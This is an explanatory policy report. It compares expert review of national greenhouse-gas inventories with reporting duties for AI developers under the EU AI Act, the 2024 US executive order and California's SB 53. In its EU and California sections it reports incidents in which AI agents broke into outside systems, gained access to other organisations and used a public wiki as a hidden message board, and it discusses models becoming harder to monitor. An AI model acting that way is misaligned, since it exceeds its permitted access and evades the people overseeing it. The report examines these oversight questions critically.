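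Eleven of the experts GAO interviewed thought that developing countries had little incentive to improve, while only one mentioned the lack of feedback from reviewers. Four attributed developed countries' improvements to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, under which a country with a poor inventory could lose access to carbon trading. GAO also assessed the two groups of countries differently. It summarised the UN teams' conclusions about developed countries' inventories but examined developing countries' inventories itself.

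The record of developing countries over time is more informative. Umemiya and White (2020), in *Global Database of National GHG Inventory (GHGI) Capacity in Developing Countries*, scored 369 inventories that 133 developing countries had submitted between 1997 and 2019. They gave each country a score for its capacity to produce an inventory, made up of three weighted parts:

- institutions, such as a coordinating body and a plan for improvement (44 per cent);
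- national circumstances, such as income per head and the quality of official statistics (31 per cent);
- technical skills, for which they used the number of experts the country had nominated to the UN (25 per cent).

They scored the inventories separately on seven indicators of quality, including how recent the data were and whether the country had recalculated earlier years. They then sorted the capacity scores into four bands, each holding a quarter of all the scores. The table gives the number of countries in each band. The dates are approximate because some countries reported earlier or later.

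| Capacity | First inventory (1997–2007) | Second inventory (2008–2014) | Latest inventory (2015–2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 5 | 31 | 48 |
| Good | 23 | 45 | 16 |
| Intermediate | 47 | 32 | 4 |
| Limited | 58 | 25 | 1 |
| No inventory submitted | – | – | 64 |

Sixty-four developing countries ended in the top two bands, of which 46 had risen from lower bands and 18 had been there from the start. Nearly all the others had not submitted a third inventory, so there was no way to tell whether their capacity had grown or shrunk. The usual summary of this work, that about half of developing countries improved and the other half did not, leaves out these distinctions.

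The change from the first inventory to the second is the most useful evidence for judging the effect of review. The number of countries in the top two bands rose from 28 to 76 while no expert team formally reviewed developing countries' inventories. Money, training or practice must have caused most of that rise. Some of the improvement in developed countries would presumably have happened without review too.

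Umemiya and White found that progress was faster between the second inventory and the third, but their figures are weak evidence that the technical analysis that started in 2015 was the cause. The 64 countries that dropped out included 33 that had never risen above the lower bands, so the remaining group was stronger to begin with. Where a country had submitted two recent inventories, the researchers counted the better one. Some of the rise throughout the period is also an artefact of the method. The researchers had no country-by-country figures for nominated experts in the earlier years, so they extrapolated backwards from a rising trend, which made every country's technical skills appear to grow.

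### Attributing improvement to review

No government or UN body ever chose at random which countries to review, so every comparison mixes the effect of review with the effects of other factors. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by having experts review a random half of the reports it receives in the first year, then comparing the next year's reports from both groups. With only a handful of developers, the result would be imprecise, but it would still be better evidence than any the climate regime has.

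The existing studies also don't clearly separate the effect of reviewers from that of everyone else who works on an inventory. Pulles assumed that recalculations were largely a response to review, but counted each country's internal checks as review along with those of the UN teams. Countries also recalculate when they get new statistics, when scientists revise an emission factor, or when they find their own mistakes, as Portugal did with its fertilizer figures. Even the small revisions in the data may therefore have had little to do with outside experts.

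Individual cases show cause and effect more clearly, and GAO describes several. After a review team pointed out to Australia that changes in cropland management affect emissions, Australia revised its 1990 figure for croplands by 138 per cent, changing them from a reported source of emissions to a net absorber. The team reviewing Greece's 2006 inventory was not satisfied with the government's answers and recommended six adjustments, which lowered the estimate of the country's baseline energy emissions from 82 million to 78 million tonnes. Reviewers changed the figures in both countries, but the team in Greece could do so because Kyoto reviewers had the power to adjust a country's estimates, a power Paris reviewers lack.

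It is harder to say whether such changes made the figures more accurate. Australia's revision concerned land use, where experts' interpretations varied so much that another review team might have prompted a different estimate. In its 2009 inventory, Germany tried newer methods for agriculture, which significantly reduced the estimate, and the review team objected that it had not followed the guidelines. Germany returned to its earlier methods the following year. This brought the inventory into line with the guidelines, but made the estimate more accurate only if the earlier methods were better.

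People who have worked in the system are more positive. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* that they had seen "material improvements" in the information countries report "as a direct result" of review. Pulles, one of the four authors, had found no significant change in the totals in his own analysis. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the joint paper is about the quality of the information reported, including explanations and methods, which can improve while the totals stay the same.

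This testimony is probably more reliable on how review helps than on how much it helps. It comes from people who have watched individual inventories change in ways that would not show up in aggregate statistics. But they have also spent much of their careers building and running the system, and they argue in their paper for more funding and training for reviewers.

According to Hanle and colleagues, review helps partly because the reviewers learn from it. An expert who spends a week examining another country's inventory goes home with ideas for improving their own country's. Two of the experts interviewed by GAO made the same point. If they are right, comparisons between reviewed and unreviewed countries understate the benefits, because unreviewed countries can also gain when their experts review other countries' inventories. Almost a fifth of the reviewers and officials who answered Pulles's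 survey came from developing countries, which had no reviews of their own at the time of the GAO study.

### Comparison with atmospheric measurements

Verifying a reported figure requires outside evidence, and for some gases atmospheric measurements provide it. Ground stations and satellites measure the concentration of a gas in the air. Researchers then use those measurements and a computer model of the winds to estimate how much of the gas was emitted and where, and compare the result with the national inventory.

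Perugini, Pellis and colleagues (2021) report in *Emerging reporting and verification needs under the Paris Agreement* that Britain, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand already use atmospheric measurements to check their own inventories. The method gives useful national estimates for methane and some fluorinated gases where there are enough observations. It is much less useful for forests and soils, because it cannot separate natural flows of carbon dioxide from those that people cause. Winds also carry gases across borders, which makes it difficult to assign emissions to small neighbouring countries.

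Scientists have used the method to detect under-reporting of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of gases used mainly in cooling, in Europe and China, and of methane in the United States. The European and American cases are the most relevant to judging expert review, because expert teams were regularly examining those inventories. If emissions were missing, the reviewers had not revealed the omission.

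A reviewer who checks a country's emissions total against companies' data will not notice a leak that a company has hidden or does not know about. The German inventory's figures for sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in electrical equipment, illustrate the problem. According to *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, estimates of this kind rely on data that companies volunteer and on assumptions about leakage, so they miss illegal and unintentional releases. Countries have no legal duty to check their figures against atmospheric measurements.

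Some of the largest gaps in reported emissions are weaker evidence about expert review than they appear. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* used atmospheric measurements to estimate emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Global emissions in 2023 were several times what countries had reported, and the estimate for eastern China was many times China's reported figure. But China's inventory had never gone through the annual reviews that developed countries face. *Repurposing of F-gases* notes that developed countries' reports accounted for only half of the world's HFC emissions, probably in part because developing countries emitted some of the rest, which better review of developed countries' reports would not have captured.

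Data on carbon dioxide from fuel are much better. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) compares the Carbon Monitor dataset with official inventories for the EU, Brazil, Russia, Britain and the United States. In 2019–2022 the combined totals differed by only 33 to 35 million tonnes a year, which is well under 1 per cent of emissions, given that the United States alone emitted more than 5 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2007. This is a weaker check than a comparison with atmospheric measurements, because Carbon Monitor, like the inventories, relies on data about economic activity. A combined total can also hide national errors that cancel out.

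Satellite studies are not always fully independent of countries' reports. *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation* started with the emissions that countries had reported, spread them over a map, and corrected them using satellite observations from May 2018 to February 2020. This is a sensible way to combine the evidence, but where the satellite data are sparse, the result will stay close to the reported figure.

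All this work was designed to measure emissions, not to isolate the effect of review, but the same methods could do both. A researcher could track the gap between reported and atmospheric estimates of one gas through successive reviews and see whether it narrowed faster in countries where reviewers had questioned the reported figure. That would test accuracy far better than comparing a country's estimates with one another.

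### Documentation, completeness and accuracy

The evidence that review helped is strongest for documentation. In 2001 only 18 of 40 developed countries submitted the document that explains their methods, and Germany and Japan had both recently left it out. By 2010 all 41 submitted one, according to GAO. The reporting guidelines had called for this document since 2000, so part of the improvement is due to the rule itself. But reviewers are best placed to improve explanations, because they can see when one is missing, ask for it and check for it next time, and the country can usually supply it without collecting new data.

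Completeness also improved, at least among developed countries. In 1998, 21 of 39 submitted their data in the common format, four of them on time. In 2010, all 41 did, 39 of them on time. Reviewers also find known sources that a country has left out, such as certain forest soils whose carbon dioxide was missing from Russia's 2009 inventory. The flat scores since 2014 suggest that most of the easy gains came early. Review may well have contributed to these gains, but nobody has separated its effect from those of tighter rules and the incentives under Kyoto. It could not help the 64 developing countries that had no third inventory to review.

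Reviewers have corrected particular errors, some of them large for the source concerned, but there is no good evidence that national totals moved closer to actual emissions. A favourable review also does not show that an inventory is precise. Russia put the uncertainty of its 2009 inventory at 40 per cent either way, or about 800 million tonnes, slightly more than Canada's total emissions. The reviewers still considered the inventory to be of generally high quality because it followed the guidelines.

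Many countries still rely on international default values, which can be badly wrong for their circumstances. Denmark's own figure for methane from sheep is twice the default. Reviewers compare a country's data with international statistics, but GAO points out that those statistics mostly come from the same governments.

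## What AI developers report to the European Commission and how it is reviewed

The European Union has already tried something close to facilitative review of AI developers. Its AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, officials could read what developers sent, ask questions and suggest improvements, but could not compel developers to answer.

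### What developers have to file

The Act itself requires few reports. Much of what the Office receives comes through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which describes how developers can meet their duties.

| Document | Basis | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Article 52 | Within two weeks | Commission |
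| Technical documentation | Article 53 | On request | AI Office and national authorities |
| Summary of training content | Article 53 | By the model's release | The public |
| Serious incident report | Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| Safety and security framework | Code | Within five business days of its adoption | AI Office |
| Model Report | Code | By the model's release | AI Office |

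Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the day it becomes known that it will. Developers book their computing well in advance, so the two weeks usually start before the model crosses the threshold. Suppose a company plans to reach the threshold by running 5,300 Nvidia A100 chips for ten weeks. If it settles the plan on the day training starts, its notification is due two weeks later, eight weeks before the model is complete.

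The developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the compute threshold. For instance, it could submit test results showing that an inefficient training method had produced a weak model. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties for systemic risk apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how autonomously it can act, which could extend these duties to capable models below the threshold. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 52*, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and with new evidence.

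The technical documentation under Article 53 covers how the developer trained and tested the model, including the computation used. The developer must keep it up to date but only has to hand it over when an authority asks, whereas countries must submit their emissions inventories by a fixed date. An AI developer could therefore keep poor records for years before anyone at the AI Office noticed. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

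Article 55 sets the most demanding duties, which apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These developers must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Only incident reporting requires them to send the authorities anything without being asked. They don't have to send the Commission the results of their tests for dangerous abilities unless it requests them.

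Developers have more time to make older models comply, generally until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The Code's safety framework and Model Report

The Code covers many of the steps between testing a model and reporting on it. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Developers that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties and must show the Commission that they meet them in another adequate way.

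The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for two main documents.

The *safety and security framework* covers the whole company. The developer uses it to define tiers of risk, explain which risks it would accept and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The developer also estimates when its models will reach the next tier and states who in the company is responsible. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model's release.

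The *Model Report* applies the framework to a single model. The developer describes the model and how it was trained, justifies the decision to release it, and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also attaches any reports by outside evaluators or explains why it used none. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months.

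For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which are especially useful to reviewers. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts at a hacking test and concludes that the model is not dangerous. A reviewer who reads the samples may find that the model failed because the test computer lacked a standard piece of software. The 20 per cent would then be a correct count of successes but a poor measure of the model's ability. As with Portugal's methane error, the evidence would be in the report itself. But the reviewer has to trust that the developer chose the samples at random, because checking that requires access to the full test records.

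The Code also defines "without undue delay" more precisely. A developer should send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days if someone has died and fifteen days for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Meta was the most prominent large developer that had not signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter when the Code opened for signature. Developers have an incentive to sign because, under the Commission's guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in signatories, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in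 more detail.

### A year of dialogue without enforcement powers

From August 2025 the Office received information from developers and discussed it with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions in its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The dialogues were meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, calls the supervision in this period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

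The dialogues had some of the features of the Paris review but lacked others.

| | Paris technical expert review | AI Office dialogues, August 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the report | Experts from other countries | Officials of the regulator |
| What they may judge | Whether the report follows the rules, not whether the target is adequate | Both the report and whether the developer is doing enough about risk |
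| What happens to the findings | The UN secretariat publishes them | They stay between the Office and the developer |
| Penalties | None | None until 2 August 2026 |

The AI Office's power to judge whether a developer is doing enough is an advantage. Its officials can tell a developer that its safeguards are too weak for the risks it has identified, while Ghana's reviewers were not allowed to say whether the country's climate target was too weak.

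The last row makes it harder to use this year as evidence. Developers knew the exact date when the Commission could start fining them. A company that rewrote its framework in June 2026 may have been following the Office's advice or preparing for August. The year shows how developers behave when penalties are coming, which may be quite different from how they would behave without any prospect of penalties.

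### What outsiders can see

The Commission has not published findings from the dialogues, so there is no counterpart to the addendum on Portugal. Nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can tell what the Office asked for, whether the developer agreed, or whether the next Model Report improved. The Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Under the Code, developers should publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to deal with the risks, but either a summary or the full report can improve while the other stays the same.

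The summary of training content is the exception because developers must publish it, so it offers a limited test of whether informal supervision worked. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described the disclosures of leading companies as vague, although open-source developers such as Hugging Face had published detailed ones. By late August, many developers had still supplied only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had written formally to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal requests about copyright.

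After a year of friendly contact, some developers had not replied. This is a poor result, but training data may be the hardest case for a facilitative approach. A detailed summary could help a publisher sue the developer for copyright infringement, so the developer has a strong reason to stay vague. The safety dialogues may have gone better, since developers also want to know whether their models are dangerous, but there is no public evidence either way.

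Outsiders also need to know which models the duties cover. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission's July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, did not name the models that developers had notified it about or the companies it was in dialogue with.

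The secrecy makes it hard even for members of the European Parliament to judge how well the system works. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but perhaps only after the blog post, or perhaps without Benifei knowing. A published log with the date of each incident report would settle such questions without revealing trade secrets.

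### Formal requests since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents and information from developers (Article 91). If these are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Before it does, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission may make legally binding.

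Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, since 3 per cent of that is only €6 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request, which gives developers a reason to report accurately.

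The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that, on safety, the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

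The Commission did not name the companies, but Virkkunen said that some developers had received no safety request because the Office had been in very close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen (2026) likewise reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. Developers could therefore largely avoid formal questions in this first round by cooperating.

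Anthropic and OpenAI had the most serious incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the activity for weeks before confirming it. Regnier said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

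By mid-October the Office had sent formal requests to both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the Office had judged insufficient. The Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had discussed the same concern on 9 October at a special meeting the Commission had convened on loss-of-control incidents.

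On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine, a recall or an evaluation under Article 92.

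By September, however, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could demand it, so this testing probably began with the developers' consent rather than under Article 92.

Any investigation will face a dispute over what the Act covers. The Act exempts research, and both companies' July incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to them. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If these lawyers are right, the Commission could not fine a company for losing control of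 a model it was still testing, but it could still raise the matter in a dialogue if the company agreed.

Lawmakers did not weaken these powers when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in regulated products, but kept the August start date for general-purpose models. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems built by the same developer that made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

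### Is the AI Office too small or too lenient?

Critics doubt that the Office has enough people for this work. Before its powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. The small staff also makes it harder to tell whether the Office prefers conversation with developers out of patience or because it cannot evaluate many models.

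Others object to the approach itself. Christoph warns that developers will draw their own conclusions if dialogues produce only vague assurances. Uuk reports on an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests by using the Act's other powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

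The case for dialogue is that it is quicker than formal procedures and gets more information from developers. Formal procedures are slow. Christoph points out that none of the Commission's early proceedings against large online platforms, under a similar law, led to a fine in the first year. For formal requests, Wilson Sonsini advises its readers to put each response through legal review and accuracy checks, because a mistake can lead to a fine. This should make the answers more reliable, but probably also narrower. An engineer on a call with the AI Office may mention a problem that a lawyer would leave out of a written reply.

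This argument is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. The Commission has not published how long its dialogues take or what they have changed. Dialogue seems well suited to explaining what a Model Report should contain to a developer that wants to get it right, but it did not persuade reluctant companies to provide training summaries. After the summer's incidents, even two developers in close contact with the Office had not voluntarily given it enough information.

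The open letter also called on the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Neither friendlier dialogue nor heavier fines would provide that capacity, but ENISA's tests could help if the results reached the officials who read the Model Reports. Those officials could then compare what a developer wrote about its model's hacking skills with what an independent team had found.

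## What AI developers report to US authorities and how it is reviewed

The US government began collecting reports from AI developers in January 2024, a year and a half before the EU's duties started, and abandoned the effort a year later. Several states have since passed reporting laws, beginning with California. Under the federal scheme, officials would have questioned developers about what they had reported, a step that California's law does not include.

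### The federal reports of 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or planned to. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

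Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training), and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

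Commerce could also ask for other information about safety and reliability. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about the combined rated speed of 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A cluster of that size could in theory complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces. Under the Act, the government may demand reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony, so in principle it could have verified what developers told it. Because the Act concerns defence supply, Commerce justified collecting the reports mainly by the needs of defence suppliers, who would have to know whether the models were reliable and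 secure enough to build into military equipment. Commerce was not trying to improve developers' reports or inform the public.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have required them to report regularly (Federal Register, 2024).

| What the company would have had to do | Time limit |
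|---|---|
| Notify the Bureau of training runs and clusters planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer the Bureau's questions | 30 days |
| Resubmit an incomplete answer | 14 days, repeated until the answer is complete |
| Answer further questions that clarify the first answers | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Confirm that it has nothing new to report | Every quarter, for seven quarters after its last notification |

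A company planning to start a large training run in August would have notified the Bureau by 15 April. If the Bureau had sent its questions a week later, the answers would have been due on 22 May, and the company would have had to clarify any unclear point within another week. Officials could have finished reviewing the report before training began, whereas Portugal's emissions review took 18 months from submission. However, the time limits applied only to companies, and the Bureau would have had no deadline for its own part.

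Much of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Under the proposed rule, companies would count this as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report roughly half the true total, so a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations could appear to be 8 × 10^25 and escape the reporting duty. The proposal's definition of training covered later stages such as fine-tuning as well as pre-training.

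The planned questions and clarifications resembled the early stages of the Paris review. But the Bureau could insist on a new answer only if the first was "incomplete", and the proposal set no standard for a good answer. It also didn't provide for outside experts or for written findings that a developer could use to improve its next report. The exchange's usefulness would have depended on the officials asking the questions.

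There is no public evidence that anyone reviewed the substance of the answers to the first survey. The Bureau wrote that it had collected information, but did not say from how many companies or describe any assessment of what they had sent. There were probably few reports, since the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that "all or virtually all models in use" had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. Officials may have studied the answers closely, but the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

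President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. The rule would have placed a modest burden on industry. The Bureau expected the survey to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's work at each of 15 companies.

### What developers publish in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

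SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the 10^26 threshold, but does not mention generating synthetic data, which the EU includes. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model to the EU and California. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, so the law does not require transparency reports for them.

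*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, requires developers to publish two documents. A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

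The *transparency report* covers a single model and is due by the day of release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include this information in the "system card", the technical description that many companies already publish with a new model.

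Under SB 53, developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request the unredacted records. SB 53 has no comparable provision, so the full version is less useful to a reviewer than it might be.

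A larger obstacle is that reviewers have almost no standards to check the documents against. The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A Paris review team could tell Portugal that its notation keys were wrong because there is a rule about them, but a Californian official who thought a developer's summary of its biological-weapons tests was too short would struggle to find a rule that it broke. The law requires a summary of the results but does not specify whether it must include the number of tests, the methods or the margin of error.

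SB 53 makes the framework binding. A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, publish a compliant document or report an incident, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. A statement does not count as false or misleading if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

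SB 53 binds developers to rules they write themselves, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. A promise to run a named test before every release is easy to break and easy to check, unlike a promise to "take appropriate steps." Expert reviewers could discourage vagueness by asking developers what "appropriate" means, but the law doesn't provide for such reviewers.

Outsiders can do some of this work because the documents are public. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say at the time whether it was investigating. Whoever was right, a competent reviewer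 would have noticed the ambiguity and asked OpenAI to clear it up before releasing the model.

This kind of scrutiny is harder in Europe. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* points out that the EU has developers disclose similar information to regulators, while California has them post it on their websites. The EU's reports are more detailed than California's, but few people can read them.

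### What developers file in confidence

Developers send two other kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. They can submit both through an online portal. Cal OES's cybersecurity centre hosts the portal's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

| | Critical safety incident report | Summary of risk from internal use |
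|---|---|---|
| Who files | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Content | Date, reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk |
| Must Cal OES review it? | Yes, if a developer filed it | The law does not say |
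| Public record | Exempt from disclosure; anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Exempt from disclosure; no annual summary |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
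- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

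If a thief copied the weights of the world's most powerful model, the first of these categories would not apply until somebody got hurt. The definition also helps explain why California did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September 2025, shortly before passing the bill, the legislature narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, has since called the gap a mistake.

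The summaries of risk from internal use may be the more valuable filings. Developers often use a new model internally, for example for research or programming, well before they release it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the most serious risks may emerge at this stage, while transparency reports cover only released models. The July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic likewise happened during testing.

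An earlier draft of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments. The final version requires them to send a summary to Cal OES instead. Business groups objected even to this, arguing that quarterly filings were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might obtain them. The law accordingly requires Cal OES to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". This is a reasonable precaution for such material, but it also means that no outsider will notice if the summaries are poor.

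The first annual summary of incidents is due to the governor and the legislature on 1 January 2027. Cal OES must combine the reports and remove names and trade secrets, so the summary will reveal little about the quality of the reporting. Because there are few developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, the summary may have only one or two incidents to describe, or none. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to report an incident, or that what happened fell outside the definition.

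The attorney general must produce a similar annual summary of whistleblower reports. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law. Like incident reports from members of the public, these disclosures give the state evidence that developers do not control. Because they come from inside the company, they are the closest thing in the law to verification. But they depend on somebody being willing to come forward, and the September amendments removed contractors from the law's protection.

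### Who reads the Californian filings

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" developers' incident reports, but the law does not specify what a review involves. It sets no criteria and does not require reviewers to know anything about AI. It also does not provide for reviewers to question the developer or give feedback, although a developer that learns more may amend its report. Like the law, the state's cost estimate distinguishes between incident reports, which Cal OES is to "review", and summaries of risk from internal use, which it is only to "receive".

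The governor's budget for 2026–27 gives an idea of the resources. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) and a second agenda from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) contain these requests for SB 53:

| Agency | Posts requested | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
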